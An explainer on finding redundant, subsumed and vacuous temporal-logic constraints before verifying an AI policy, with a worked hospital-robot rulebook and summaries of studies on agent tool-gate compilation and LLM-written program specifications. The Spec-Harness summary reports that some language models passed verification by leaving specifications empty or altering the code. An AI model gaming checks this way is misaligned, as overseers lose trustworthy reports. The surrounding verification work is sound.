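# Finding redundant, subsumed and vacuous constraints before verifying an AI policy

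## Kinds of constraint that add nothing, with a worked set of nine

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually automated, to establish that a system behaves as its designers require. For an AI system that acts, the proof involves a *policy*, the function by which the system chooses its actions, and a *world model*, a formal description of the environment in which those actions take effect. A policy running in a world model generates behaviours, which are sequences of situations that could follow one another. A verifier tries to prove that every such behaviour satisfies a list of *constraints*. Long lists tend to contain constraints that add nothing to the result. Some follow from other constraints on the list, and some hold only because the situation they address never arises.

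*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known version of this arrangement in AI safety. It combines a world model, a safety specification (a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable) and a verifier, which produces an auditable proof that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. The specification can be a set of specifications, and the paper's sketch for self-driving cars uses a "rulebook" of many ranked rules.

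Such rules come from people in different fields. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, worked with 233 rules from nine case studies, including care robots, drones that look for tree disease, and factory robots. The teams included ethicists, lawyers, philosophers, psychologists, safety analysts and engineers. Two team members may write separate rules for the same requirement, one based on a social norm about patients' privacy and the other on a data protection law. Such lists will probably get longer. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Ammann names as an open problem how diverse groups of stakeholders should deliberate over acceptable risks and safety specifications.

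Every constraint on the list takes work to verify. *Efficient Verification of Multi-Property Designs* (2017) considers two procedures: proving each property separately, which takes one run per property, and joining them all with "and" into a single aggregate property, which takes one run if everything holds. If the aggregate fails, the engineer has to remove the properties that failed and start again, and one counterexample may not explain all the failures. Developers also have to repeat this work whenever they retrain the policy, because a retrained policy needs a new proof. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give this overhead as a reason to avoid redundancy, and add that a redundant line is often a sign that its writer meant something else.

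### Notation

The constraints below are formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), which is ordinary logic with operators for time. A formula is true or false of a single behaviour, which is a sequence of steps. In the example, each step lasts one minute. Formulas are built from statements that are true or false at each step, such as *call* (someone on a ward has called the robot) or *slow* (the robot is below a set speed).

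- G p, "always p": p is true now and at every later step.
- F p, "eventually p": p is true now or at some later step.
- F≤5 p, "p within 5 minutes": p is true now or at one of the next five steps.
- X p, "next p": p is true at the next step.
- ¬p, p ∧ q, p ∨ q: not p; p and q; p or q.
- p → q, "if p then q": false only where p is true and q is false.

F≤2 p is shorthand for p ∨ X p ∨ X X p, so the bounded operator shortens formulas but doesn't let LTL express anything new. LTL normally describes infinite behaviours, but work on learned policies often uses a version for finite episodes, in which X p is false at the last step because there is no next step.

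Most stakeholders' constraints have the shape G(trigger → response). Constraints in the system Feng and colleagues used have almost the same shape in English, "when trigger then response", with an optional time limit. If the trigger never occurs, the implication is true at every step by the definition of →, so the constraint holds whatever the system does.

A set of constraints *entails* another constraint when every behaviour that satisfies the set also satisfies the other. "Every behaviour" means every logically possible sequence of steps, including those no robot or building could produce. Entailment is a relation between formulas and is easy to confuse with implication (→), which is a symbol inside a formula.

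### The hospital robot

A hospital wants to verify a policy for a robot that carries medicines and linen between wards. Nine groups have each contributed one constraint.

| | Contributed by | Constraint | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Nurses | G(call → F≤5 arrive) | After a call, the robot arrives within 5 minutes |
| C2 | Management | G(call → F≤10 arrive) | After a call, the robot arrives within 10 minutes |
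| C3 | Safety officer | G(person → slow) | Near a person, the robot is slow |
| C4 | Patients | G(slow → quiet) | Whenever the robot is slow, it is quiet |
| C5 | Visitors | G(person → quiet) | Near a person, the robot is quiet |
| C6 | Fire service | G(alarm → F≤1 exit_clear) | After a fire alarm, the exit is clear within 1 minute |
| C7 | Insurer | G(battery > 100 → X docked) | If the battery reads above 100, the robot is docked at the next step |
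| C8 | Porters | G(blocked → F≤2 retreat) | If the robot finds its corridor blocked, it retreats within 2 minutes |
| C9 | Union | G¬(person ∧ ¬slow) | The robot is never near a person without being slow |

The battery gauge runs from 0 to 100. The world model includes wards, corridors, people, calls and a battery, but no fire alarm. Only one corridor in the building can be blocked, and the policy to be verified always takes another route.

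### Two kinds of automatic check

A *satisfiability check* searches for any behaviour that makes one or more formulas true together. It needs no world model. *LTLGuard* (2026), which presents a tool for translating English into LTL with small language models, describes two possible results. If the formulas are satisfiable, the checker returns an example behaviour. If they are not, it returns an *unsatisfiable core*, a smaller part of the input that is already contradictory.

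Knowing that the nine constraints are satisfiable is of little use on its own, because a robot that stands still and silent in an empty building, with no calls and no alarms, satisfies all of them. The check is more useful when one constraint is negated. If no behaviour satisfies ¬C7, then C7 can never fail. If no behaviour satisfies C1 and ¬C2 together, then C1 entails C2.

A *model check* determines whether every behaviour of a model satisfies a formula. *Analysing Sanity of Requirements for Avionics Systems* (Barnat, Bauch and colleagues, 2015) explains the standard method. The tool builds an automaton, a simple abstract machine, that accepts exactly the behaviours that violate the formula. It then combines this automaton with the model and searches for a behaviour that belongs to both. If it finds none, the model satisfies the formula.

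When a check fails, the engineer gets a counterexample to study. When it succeeds, most tools give no evidence of why the formula holds, as *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (1999) points out. Its example is the requirement that every request is eventually followed by a grant. A system that never sends requests gets the same passing result as one that handles them correctly. The remedy the paper studies is to ask for an "interesting witness", a behaviour that satisfies the requirement and contains a request.

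Two complexity classes describe how hard these checks can get. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can verify quickly. Entailment between constraints about a single moment, such as C3, C4, C5 and C9, is in coNP because one combination of true and false values is enough to refute it. A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, though the running time may grow exponentially. Satisfiability for LTL in general is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, but checks are often easier in practice because individual constraints tend to be short.

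### Redundant, subsumed, vacuous, inherently vacuous

A constraint is *redundant* when the other constraints in the set together entail it, so deleting it doesn't change which behaviours are permitted. C5 is redundant because C3 makes the robot slow near people and C4 makes it quiet when it is slow. The robot is therefore already quiet near people, as the visitors asked.

A *subsumed* constraint is entailed by a single other constraint, which is the simplest case of redundancy. Any arrival within five minutes is also an arrival within ten, so C1 subsumes C2. C5 is redundant but not subsumed, because C3 and C4 entail it only together, and a tool that compares constraints only in pairs will miss it. C3 and C9 are the same constraint in different words, so they subsume each other and the hospital can delete either one. If it deletes both because the tool flagged both, the policy no longer protects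 anyone near the robot from its speed, and C5 is no longer redundant.

Small edits to the rest of the set can change these verdicts. In one example from Feng and colleagues, a care robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request unless the user is underdressed. Two more rules require the robot to signal that it will open them, with the same exception, and to open them within 20 minutes of the signal. Those two rules make the 30-minute rule redundant, but it would no longer be redundant if the 20 minutes were changed to 40.

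A different fault arises when the rest of the set makes it impossible for a constraint's trigger to occur without a violation. Feng and colleagues call this a *vacuous conflict*. In their example, the 30-minute curtain rule is paired with one that forbids opening the curtains within 40 minutes of a request. The pair passes a satisfiability check because both rules hold as long as no dressed user ever asks, but any such request forces a violation. None of the nine hospital constraints has a vacuous conflict, but a set that passes an ordinary consistency check can still have one.

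A constraint is *vacuous* in a model when the model satisfies it and some part of it has no effect on that result. Barnat and colleagues define a part as having no effect if the model still satisfies the constraint whatever formula replaces that part. C6 is vacuous in the hospital's world model. No alarm ever sounds in that model, so it would satisfy C6 whatever the fire service had written after the arrow.

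Testing every possible replacement would take too long, but *polarity* makes it unnecessary. A part of a formula has positive polarity if making it true more often makes the whole formula easier to satisfy, and negative polarity if that makes the formula harder to satisfy. In C6, *exit_clear* is positive and *alarm* is negative. The most demanding replacement is "false" for a positive part and "true" for a negative one, so one replacement is enough to test a part that appears once. Replacing *exit_clear* with "false" in C6 leaves the requirement that no alarm ever sounds, which the world model meets.

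Redundancy and vacuity can occur separately. C5 is redundant but not vacuous, because people walk past the robot all day and its noise matters each time. C6 is vacuous, but the other eight constraints do not entail it, and it would become a substantive requirement if somebody added alarms to the world model.

An *inherently vacuous* constraint is equivalent to a simpler one in every model, so changing the environment cannot make it non-vacuous. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, by Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, gives the example G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant). Since the system is always either busy or not, *busy* makes no difference, and the formula reduces to G F grant, which means that grants keep coming forever. The extreme case is a constraint equivalent to "true", which every system satisfies. C7 is an example once we account for the gauge's range.

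There seem to be two ways to define a vacuous formula. One requires that the formula be equivalent to a version of itself with one part replaced, and the other that every system satisfying the formula do so vacuously. Fisman and colleagues proved that the two definitions are equivalent, although the second looks weaker because the idle part might differ from system to system. If each part of the formula matters in at least one system that satisfies it, those systems can be combined into one that can start out as any of them. The combined system satisfies the formula, and every part matters in it. So a formula that every system satisfies vacuously must have one part that is idle in all of them. The proof needs systems with more than one possible behaviour. On a single behaviour, p ∨ q is always vacuous, since whichever half is true makes the other unnecessary, although there is nothing wrong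 with the formula itself.

Inherent vacuity also covers cases that a search for redundant constraints will miss. Fisman and colleagues describe a specification written by several people. One line requires that mode A always lead to some result, another requires that mode B lead to the same result, and a third requires that the system always be in one mode or the other. No line follows from the other two, but together they reduce to the third line plus the requirement that the result keep occurring, whichever mode the system is in. Fisman and colleagues note that the writers may want to keep the longer version anyway, in case the modes need different treatment later.

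C8 is vacuous under the candidate policy but not in the hospital's world model. Without a policy, the world model contains every behaviour that the robot's available actions could produce, including driving into the corridor and finding it blocked. Once a policy chooses the actions, only some of those behaviours remain. Under the candidate policy the robot never finds the corridor blocked, so the porters' constraint passes without showing whether the robot would retreat. Bacchiani (2026) argues in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* that a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) can satisfy its specification with probability one and never meet the situation that the specification addresses. The next round of training could produce a policy that uses the corridor, and C8 would then test whether the robot retreats.

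The verdict on C7 depends on its formula and the meaning of its terms. The verdicts on C2, C5 and the pair C3 and C9 depend on the rest of the list. The verdict on C6 depends on the world model, and the verdict on C8 depends on one policy.

### The order of the checks

The checks run in the following order, cheapest first.

1. **Each constraint alone.** This stage catches C7, provided that the checker knows the range of the gauge. A tool that treats "battery > 100" as an unexplained symbol will let it through.
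2. **The set together.** This stage catches C2 and C5, and reports C3 and C9 as duplicates.
3. **The set against the world model, with no policy chosen.** This stage catches C6.
4. **The policy in the world model.** This stage catches C8.

C1 and C4 come through all four, along with whichever of C3 and C9 the hospital keeps.

The stages run in this order mainly because the earlier ones usually take less computation. Checking one constraint alone means running a satisfiability check on a single short formula. Checking the set means looking for a behaviour that violates one constraint and satisfies the other eight, so each run has a formula several times longer, and in the worst case the work grows exponentially with that length. The third stage adds the states of the world model, and their number multiplies with each variable. A hospital with 200 positions for the robot, 101 battery readings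 and five further yes-or-no facts has 646,400 states. The fourth stage repeats the work on a model of that kind for every candidate policy. With a tiny world model and several hundred constraints, the third stage could take less computation than the second, but the second would still go first because it can run before anyone has built a world model. Rozier and Vardi also note that checks on the formulas themselves can run before there is a model, and caution that these checks will miss many errors.

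Running the stages out of order can also produce misleading results. Dokhanchi and colleagues first test whether a specification is contradictory or trivially true, then check for redundancy, then for vacuity, and return a specification to its writer as soon as it fails. If one constraint contradicts itself, no behaviour satisfies it, so any set that includes it entails everything, and every other constraint will look redundant. A trivially true constraint such as C7 causes a milder problem. Any set entails it, so a redundancy check run first would report it as redundant, and the insurer would look for a duplicate that does not exist.

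The later stages also cannot replace the first. *LTL Satisfiability Checking* considers a constraint G(b1 → F b2) in which b1 and b2 turn out to be logically equivalent. Every system satisfies it, because the response occurs at the same moment as the trigger, yet the vacuity checks used at the time did not catch it. A hospital version would be G(arrive → F≤5 arrive). The robot arrives somewhere every few minutes, so the trigger occurs constantly and the constraint looks well tested.

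The early verdicts also last longer. C7 stays empty as long as the gauge runs from 0 to 100. The verdicts on C2 and C5 hold until somebody edits the list, and the verdict on C6 holds until somebody revises the world model. The hospital has to check C8 again each time it trains a new policy.

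## Checking each constraint on its own

The first stage needs only a constraint's formula and the ranges of its variables. It has five steps: rewrite the formula in a standard form, test whether it can hold, test whether it can fail, test whether its trigger can occur, and test whether every part of it matters. All but the first are satisfiability checks on a short formula. C7, the insurer's constraint on a battery reading above 100, passes the second and third steps but fails the fourth.

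### Rewriting the formula

The checker first puts the formula in *negation normal form* by moving each negation inward until it stands directly in front of a basic statement such as *docked*. It mainly replaces p → q with ¬p ∨ q, ¬G p with F ¬p, and ¬F p with G ¬p. C7 becomes G(¬(battery > 100) ∨ X docked). Finite episodes need an extra "next" operator that is true at the last step, because at that step ¬X p is true but X ¬p is false.

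In normal form, every basic statement has positive polarity when taken together with its negation sign, if it has one. The most demanding replacement for both is therefore always "false", which simplifies the fifth step.

Rewriting can also expose a mistake. Fisman and colleagues consider the English requirement that if a grant does not come one cycle after a request, it must not come two cycles after it either. A plausible but wrong translation is G ¬(req → X(¬grant → X grant)). Its normal form is G(req ∧ X(¬grant ∧ X ¬grant)), which requires a request at every step and forbids every grant after the first step. Neither condition was intended, and both are hard to see in the original formula.

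If a constraint contains both speed > 100 and speed > 80, and the checker gives each comparison its own symbol, it will consider impossible behaviours in which the vehicle is faster than 100 but not faster than 80. Dokhanchi and colleagues avoid this by dividing the number line into non-overlapping pieces. They keep a symbol *a* for speeds above 100, add a symbol *c* for speeds above 80 and up to 100, and replace speed > 80 with a ∨ c. With n comparisons there can be up to 2^n pieces, though a single constraint rarely contains more than three or four comparisons.

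### Whether the constraint can hold, and whether it can fail

If no behaviour satisfies the formula, no policy can satisfy it either, and the constraint goes back to its writer. If no behaviour satisfies the formula's negation, the formula is a tautology and the constraint forbids nothing.

Tautologies are easy to write by accident. In an online survey, Dokhanchi and colleagues asked people who knew temporal logic to formalise this sentence: at some time in the first 30 seconds, the vehicle's speed will go over 100 and stay above 100 for 20 seconds. One respondent with a background in formal logic wrote, in effect, F≤30(fast → G≤20 fast), where G≤20 means "at every moment of the next 20 seconds". The formula should have "and" in place of the implication. As written, it is true of every possible drive. If the vehicle is slow at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the implication holds at that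 moment because its trigger is false. If the vehicle is never slow in that time, the implication holds at the start because the next 20 seconds are all fast.

Fisman and colleagues describe a similar mistake. A novice who wants an error signal to stay on forever once it is on may write that once the signal is on, it stays on until it is on. The "until" condition is met immediately, so the formula is a tautology.

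C7 passes both tests if the checker is given no information about the gauge. A behaviour in which the reading stays at 50 satisfies C7. A behaviour in which the reading is 120 and the robot is undocked a minute later satisfies the negation of C7, F(battery > 100 ∧ X ¬docked). C7 therefore looks like an ordinary constraint that a policy could violate.

### Whether the trigger can occur

At the fourth step, the checker receives the gauge's range as an additional formula, G(0 ≤ battery ≤ 100), and searches for a behaviour that satisfies both this and F(battery > 100). None exists, so C7's trigger can never occur. The splitting technique alone would not have found this, because C7 contains only one comparison and there is no other for it to overlap with, so somebody has to supply the range.

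If the checker had known the range one step earlier, it would have reported C7 as a tautology. A separate test of the trigger is still useful because it gives the insurer a more specific message. G(call → battery ≤ 100) is also a tautology, but its trigger occurs all day and the fault is in the response. The test also finds impossible triggers in constraints that can be violated. If the insurer had written G(battery > 100 → X docked) ∧ G(battery < 10 → X docked) as one constraint, it could be violated through its second half, and only a test of each trigger would show that the first half never applies.

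Ranges are a small part of the world model. They can go into the first stage because an engineer can usually get them from a data sheet or a software interface, long before anyone has modelled the building.

### Whether every part matters

A constraint can be satisfiable and violable, with a trigger that occurs, and still be inherently vacuous, meaning that part of it makes no difference in any system. Fisman and colleagues define this by *mutation*, a change to the formula. They replace a part ψ of a formula φ with a new statement x, and require the result to hold however x behaves over time. They write this stronger formula as ∀x.φ[ψ ← x]. If it is equivalent to φ for some choice of ψ, then φ is inherently vacuous.

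The earlier argument about combined systems showed that this definition is equivalent to vacuity in all systems, so the engineer can check for such vacuity by testing the formula alone, without searching through systems.

The test is a satisfiability check. The stronger formula always implies φ, since ψ itself is one of the ways x could behave. Only the reverse implication, from φ to the stronger formula, needs checking, and it fails exactly when some behaviour satisfies φ ∧ ¬φ[ψ ← x]. Such a behaviour shows that ψ matters, because φ holds on it but would fail if ψ were replaced by a different choice of x.

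C1, the nurses' constraint, shows what a pass looks like. Its normal form is G(¬call ∨ F≤5 arrive), with two basic statements to test.

- Replacing *arrive* with "false" leaves G ¬call. A behaviour with a call and an arrival three minutes later satisfies C1 but not G ¬call, so *arrive* matters.
- Replacing ¬call with "false" leaves G F≤5 arrive. A behaviour with no calls and no arrivals satisfies C1 but not this, so *call* matters.

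A checker can replace one occurrence of a part at a time or all of them together, and the two methods catch different faults. In G(arrive → F≤5 arrive), replacing either occurrence alone changes the meaning, so testing one occurrence at a time finds nothing wrong. Replacing both with x gives G(x → F≤5 x), which is true whatever x is, so the second test flags the constraint. In docked ∨ F docked, the first *docked* is idle, because a robot that is docked now is also docked "now or later". Replacing both occurrences with x gives a formula that fails when x is never true, so that test misses the idle part. Fisman and colleagues prove that each test can catch faults the other misses, so a cautious engineer would run both.

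They treat this choice as one of four settings of a framework. Another setting is whether the mutation strengthens or weakens the formula. Strengthening finds the idle part of docked ∨ F docked. In docked ∧ F docked, the second half is idle, but only weakening, which replaces that half with "true", shows this. Redundancy across a set is a special case of the weakening test, applied to all the constraints joined by "and".

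A third setting is the goal, where a designer can ask whether a strictly stronger formula, rather than an equivalent one, is still achievable. If it is, the original may be looser than it needs to be. Fisman and colleagues apply this to a requirement that each request eventually be followed by a grant of type 1 or type 2. Requiring type 1 and requiring type 2 are each achievable, and seeing this, the writer may realise that the system should give both.

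The last setting separates *closed* systems from *open* ones. In an open system, the environment controls some of the variables. The hospital robot chooses *slow* and *quiet*, but not *call* or *person*. Suppose a constraint offers two alternatives, and the first can hold only if the corridor empties after every visit. No policy can guarantee that, so the first alternative has no effect for anyone designing a policy, even though it changes which behaviours the formula describes.

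For closed systems, checking whether one given part is idle is PSPACE-complete, like LTL satisfiability. The fifth step is therefore no harder in the worst case than the second, except that the checker repeats it for each part of the formula. One combination of settings is harder, because replacing all occurrences and asking only for an achievable stronger version takes exponential space. For open systems, the problem is complete for doubly exponential time, so the running time can grow as an exponential of an exponential. Deciding whether any policy could satisfy the formula is equally hard.

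Replacing a flagged formula with the shorter one is not always the right fix. The mistranslated grant requirement is inherently vacuous because it forbids grants at every step after the first, which leaves its second *grant* with no effect. Simplifying the formula would still leave the requirement wrong, so it is more useful to go back to the English.

### Constraints with time limits

The hospital's constraints use whole minutes, so plain LTL can express them. Constraints on vehicles and other physical machines often refer to continuous time and are usually written in *metric interval temporal logic* (MITL), which adds time intervals to F and G. Satisfiability for MITL is EXPSPACE-complete, a harder class than PSPACE.

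Dokhanchi and colleagues built a debugging procedure for a fragment of MITL. It splits the numeric comparisons, converts the formula to normal form and then runs the tests in the order already described. They call the pair of tests for whether the constraint can hold and can fail *validity*. Their redundancy test covers the parts of a single specification joined by "and", and their vacuity test replaces one basic statement at a time with "false".

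They tried it on 87 specifications from a study of VISPEC, a tool in which people draw a requirement and receive a formula. Twenty participants came from a university and had little or no experience with requirements, and ten came from industry and worked with requirements. Each had to formalise ten English sentences about a car. Five specifications failed the validity test. Of the remaining 82, nine had a redundant part, and of the 73 left after that, five were vacuous. The other 68 passed. In total, 19 of the 87 specifications (22%) had a fault that a program could find without interpreting the English sentence.

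One of the five invalid formulas was the same tautology that the survey respondent had written. Another participant translated that sentence, about going over 100 and staying there for 20 seconds, as F≤30 fast ∧ F≤20 fast. The tool reported the first half as redundant, since a car that is fast within 20 seconds is also fast within 30. Deleting that half would not have fixed the real mistake, which was translating "stay above" as a second "eventually".

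A third specification, written for the longest sentence in the study, required two conditions to hold at some moment within 40 seconds. First, if the speed is over 80, the engine must exceed 4,000 revolutions per minute within 20 seconds. Second, the speed must be over 100 for the next 30 seconds. The second condition already requires a speed above 100 at that moment, so speeds between 80 and 100 cannot matter. The tool detected this only because it had split the two speed comparisons.

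That verdict took 39,645 seconds, or about eleven hours, nearly all of it spent proving that modified formulas had no satisfying behaviour. A second vacuous specification took almost five hours for the same reason. The tautology took only 7 seconds, and two of the redundancies took 14 and 29 seconds. These checks run offline, so a few slow cases are tolerable, but several hundred timed constraints could take a long time on such a solver.

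If a formula in normal form uses only G or only F, the checker can save time by first dropping the time limits and testing the plain LTL version. For formulas that use only G, a satisfiable LTL version proves that the timed one is satisfiable too, because any behaviour that satisfies "always" also satisfies "for the next 40 seconds". For formulas that use only F, an unsatisfiable LTL version proves that the timed one is unsatisfiable. On eight formulas the LTL solver answered in about 0.05 seconds, 36 to 333 times faster than the MITL solver, so this test adds almost no time even when its result is inconclusive.

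### Rules that a language model extracts from a document

Many constraints on AI systems start as prose, such as a company's instructions to its customer service staff. A language model can turn that prose into formal rules, but those rules need checking as carefully as a person's first draft. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measures the errors in this translation. Its compiler reads written rules and produces a gate for an *agent*, a language model that acts by calling software tools, such as one that changes a booking. The gate allows or blocks each call without consulting a model.

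Each rule names the tools it guards and a condition from a fixed vocabulary. A *precondition* blocks a guarded tool until its condition is true, such as "the user has confirmed". A *prohibition* blocks the tool while its condition is true, such as "the ticket is basic economy". The language model extracts candidate rules five times, because its answers vary, and a majority vote decides which to keep. Before the vote, a pass named RESOLVE checks each candidate using only the list of tools and two tables. One table lists which tools can change each condition, and the other lists which arguments (information passed in a tool call, such as a booking number) each condition reads.

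RESOLVE repairs or rejects a candidate for any of these faults:

- **Self-blocking.** The rule guards a tool that the agent must use to satisfy the rule.
- **Overreach.** The rule demands the user's confirmation for tools that only look things up.
- **Argument mismatch.** The condition reads an argument that the guarded tool does not have.
- **Unsatisfiable condition.** No tool in the domain can ever clear the condition.
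- **Unscoped wildcard.** The rule covers "all tools", and nothing narrows it to particular ones.

The first test documents were the airline and retail rulebooks of τ²-bench, a public benchmark for customer service agents. The extraction model was a fairly small open-weight model with 26 billion parameters.

| Fate of the candidates in Yu and colleagues | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from five extractions | 79 | 53 |
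| Self-blocking | 0 | 4 |
| Overreach | 5 | 0 |
| Argument mismatch | 8 | 1 |
| Unsatisfiable condition | 5 | 0 |
| Unscoped wildcard | 11 | 2 |
| All structural defects | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |
| Lost the majority vote | 3 | 1 |
| Merged as duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| Rules enforced | 10 | 5 |

Most of the drop from 79 to 10 and from 53 to 5 comes from merging, because five extractions from the same document produce most rules several times. The number of structural defects is more informative, because every defective candidate named real tools and looked like a working rule.

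The retail rulebook requires the agent to authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so no retail conversation could have got past its first step. RESOLVE removed those two tools from the rule and kept the rest. One of the five airline candidates with an unsatisfiable condition required authentication, although that domain has no authentication tool.

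The checks were still needed with a stronger extraction model. When Yu and colleagues compiled the airline rules with a frontier model, six of its 91 candidates had an argument mismatch. Another required authentication for all 14 airline tools and would have refused every call. In a separate experiment with the small model, they switched off all the checks on a fixed pool of candidates. The compiler produced 14 airline rules, 8 of which could not function, and 5 retail rules, 3 of which could not function. With the checks on, it produced 8 airline rules and 4 retail rules, all of which could function.

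### Defects that block everything and defects that block nothing

The authentication rule blocks everything it guards, but it is still satisfiable in temporal logic because an agent that never calls a tool satisfies it. A hospital constraint could have the same flaw if it forbids a robot to move until someone has cleared it at the front desk, and the robot starts the day in the basement. This constraint would pass the ordinary satisfiability check. RESOLVE catches the equivalent fault because its table records which actions change which conditions, which is a small part of a world model.

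On τ²-bench, a condition that reads a missing argument would block the tool permanently. Yu and colleagues also adapted their system to AgentDojo, a benchmark with banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. There, a prohibition's condition evaluates to "false" if it reads a missing argument. A prohibition blocks only while its condition is true, so the rule never blocks anything.

One such rule was meant to stop the agent from sending things to unknown recipients. Its condition reads an argument named *recipient*, but the email tool's argument is named *recipients*, so the condition never found a recipient to check. Several rules in the messaging, travel and office domains had this fault, and these pairings of rule and tool blocked nothing in any run. Like C7, they have a trigger that cannot occur because of a fact about the interface that the formula does not contain.

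People will notice a rule that blocks everything as soon as it stops the first test conversation, but they may take much longer to notice one that blocks nothing, because it produces no errors or complaints and looks the same in a log as a rule that every agent obeys. For this reason, Yu and colleagues designed their compiler to favour preconditions for confirmations and authorisations, since a precondition with missing data blocks the call and somebody will investigate.

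Repairing an idle rule can stop an agent from completing legitimate tasks. On AgentDojo, the compiler replaced the idle condition with a broader one that checks any target of the call, including channels and web addresses. In the messaging domain, where this repair was the only change, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. Many of those tasks involve a channel or link that the agent finds by reading messages, but the broader condition blocks any target the user has not named, a conflict nobody had noticed while the rule was idle.

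### Specifications that verify and say little

Researchers who use language models to write specifications for existing programs face the same problem on a larger scale. Each specification has a *precondition*, which limits the inputs it covers, and a *postcondition*, which describes the correct output. These correspond to a constraint's trigger and response. A verifier then tries to prove that the program meets the specification, and many studies count each proof as a success.

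Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, examined 14,936 specifications of Java methods that six language models and two older tools had written and a verifier had passed. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and more than half of those were the original program with nothing added. In one configuration, all 255 "verified" outputs for a benchmark were unannotated programs. In another 5.6% of the specifications, the model had altered the code.

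Misu and colleagues took correct input-output pairs for each method and used the verifier to check whether the specification accepted them. They then changed the outputs slightly, for example by adding one to a number, and checked whether the specification rejected them. Only 35.6% of the verified specifications accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones. This score is rough, since it matched the judgement of two human raters on 67 of 100 specifications, but the gap between 100% and 35.6% is too wide for rating error to explain.

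The most extreme results came from Houdini, an older tool that uses templates instead of a language model. Houdini starts with many candidate conditions and deletes those that the verifier refutes. The verifier assumes preconditions are true, so it never refutes them, and they accumulate until they contradict one another. In 90.7% of Houdini's verified specifications with a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input in the tests. Houdini had the highest verification rate of all the methods, 94.2% on one of the two benchmarks, but about 2% of its specifications there were adequate by the measure above. Testing each precondition on its own for satisfiability would catch the ones that contradict themselves.

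Misu and colleagues also gave their scores to coding agents as feedback. On a benchmark of 120 methods, the share with an adequate specification rose from 60% to 75% for OpenAI's Codex and from 52% to 62% for Anthropic's Claude Code. But Claude Code's verification rate fell from 86% to 74%, since a stronger specification is harder to prove.

### Formulas that pass every check and are still wrong

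None of these checks tests whether a formula matches what its writer meant. Dokhanchi and colleagues provide an example in their test of an automatic transmission. The English requirement is that within 10 seconds the speed exceeds 80, and from then on the engine speed stays below 4,500. The formula is F≤10(speed ≥ 80 → G≤30 engine ≤ 4500), again with "if" in place of "and". This formula is not a tautology, because a car violates it by doing at least 80 throughout the first ten seconds and keeping its engine above 4,500 throughout. Its trigger can occur, and both of its parts matter. But any car that starts from rest satisfies it at time zero, because its speed is below 80. In 1,996 of 2,000 simulated drives, the speed never reached 80 in the first ten seconds, and all of those drives satisfy the formula.

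Language models make mistakes of this kind too. A telecom rulebook that Yu and colleagues used during development requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a rule against sending a payment request while a bill is overdue, the only time one should be sent. The rule passed every check in RESOLVE. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded conversations in which an agent without the gate had completed its task. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests. The same condition also guarded the tool that restores a suspended phone line, but it refused none of the 44 calls to that tool, so only its pairing with payment requests was wrong.

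Smaller deviations are harder to spot, as with two rules that function but misstate the original policy. The airline rule "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a block on every call to the tool that updates flights. This is too strong, because that tool also changes the cabin, which the rulebook allows on a basic economy ticket. On AgentDojo, a clause requiring that the user had requested a calendar event's title and participants became a test of whether the user had requested any change, which is too weak.

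The best evidence on how often this happens comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* They gave three language models 903 incorrect C programs, each with the English requirement it was supposed to meet, and asked for a specification for each. The models did not know that the programs were wrong. A specification that follows the requirement should fail verification, because the program does not meet the requirement. Each model produced a specification that matched the requirement for only about a quarter of the programs, and the strongest model did barely better than the others (26.0% against 24.6% and 24.3%). These figures come from automatic tests whose results agreed only moderately with human judgments, and the method could not classify many of the strongest model's more complex specifications.

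Wang and colleagues classified 185 specifications across the three models as wrongly passing. Of these, 74 were too weak to expose the bug, and the checks in this stage could have caught some of them. In the other 111, the model had specified what the faulty program actually did.

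## Finding constraints implied by the others

With C7 sent back to the insurer, eight hospital constraints go on to the second stage, where the checker compares them with one another.

### The entailment test

Call the whole set R and pick one constraint r from it. If r is redundant, no behaviour satisfies the rest of R and violates r. Violating r is the same as satisfying ¬r, so r is redundant in R exactly when this formula is unsatisfiable:

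(R without r) ∧ ¬r

One satisfiability check therefore decides whether the other constraints imply r. If the checker finds a behaviour, r is not redundant, because it is the only constraint in the set that rules that behaviour out.

Verifying the reduced set of constraints is enough. Suppose r is redundant and a verifier proves that every behaviour of the policy in the world model satisfies the rest of R. The rest of R entails r for every logically possible sequence of steps, including the policy's behaviours, so those behaviours also satisfy r. This argument uses no facts about the policy or the world model, so the result also holds for the next policy. Several constraints can be deleted in this way, provided that the ones left at the end entail every deleted constraint.

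A policy that violates r must violate at least one of the other constraints, so the verifier still catches it without r but reports it as a violation of another constraint. If the hospital deletes C5 and the robot is noisy near a visitor, the verifier will report a violation of the safety officer's rule or the patients' rule. The test also misses constraints that follow from the others only because of some fact about the building, which can be found only with the world model.

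### The procedure

1. Check that some behaviour satisfies all the constraints together. If none does, stop and return the contradiction to its writers.
2. Merge duplicates, meaning constraints that entail each other.
3. Compare the remaining constraints in pairs and delete any constraint that another one entails.
4. Test each remaining constraint against all the rest, and list the redundant ones.
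5. Delete one constraint from the list and retest the others on it against the smaller set. Repeat until none is redundant.
6. Keep any constraint whose check runs out of time.
7. Check that the constraints left over entail all the deleted ones.

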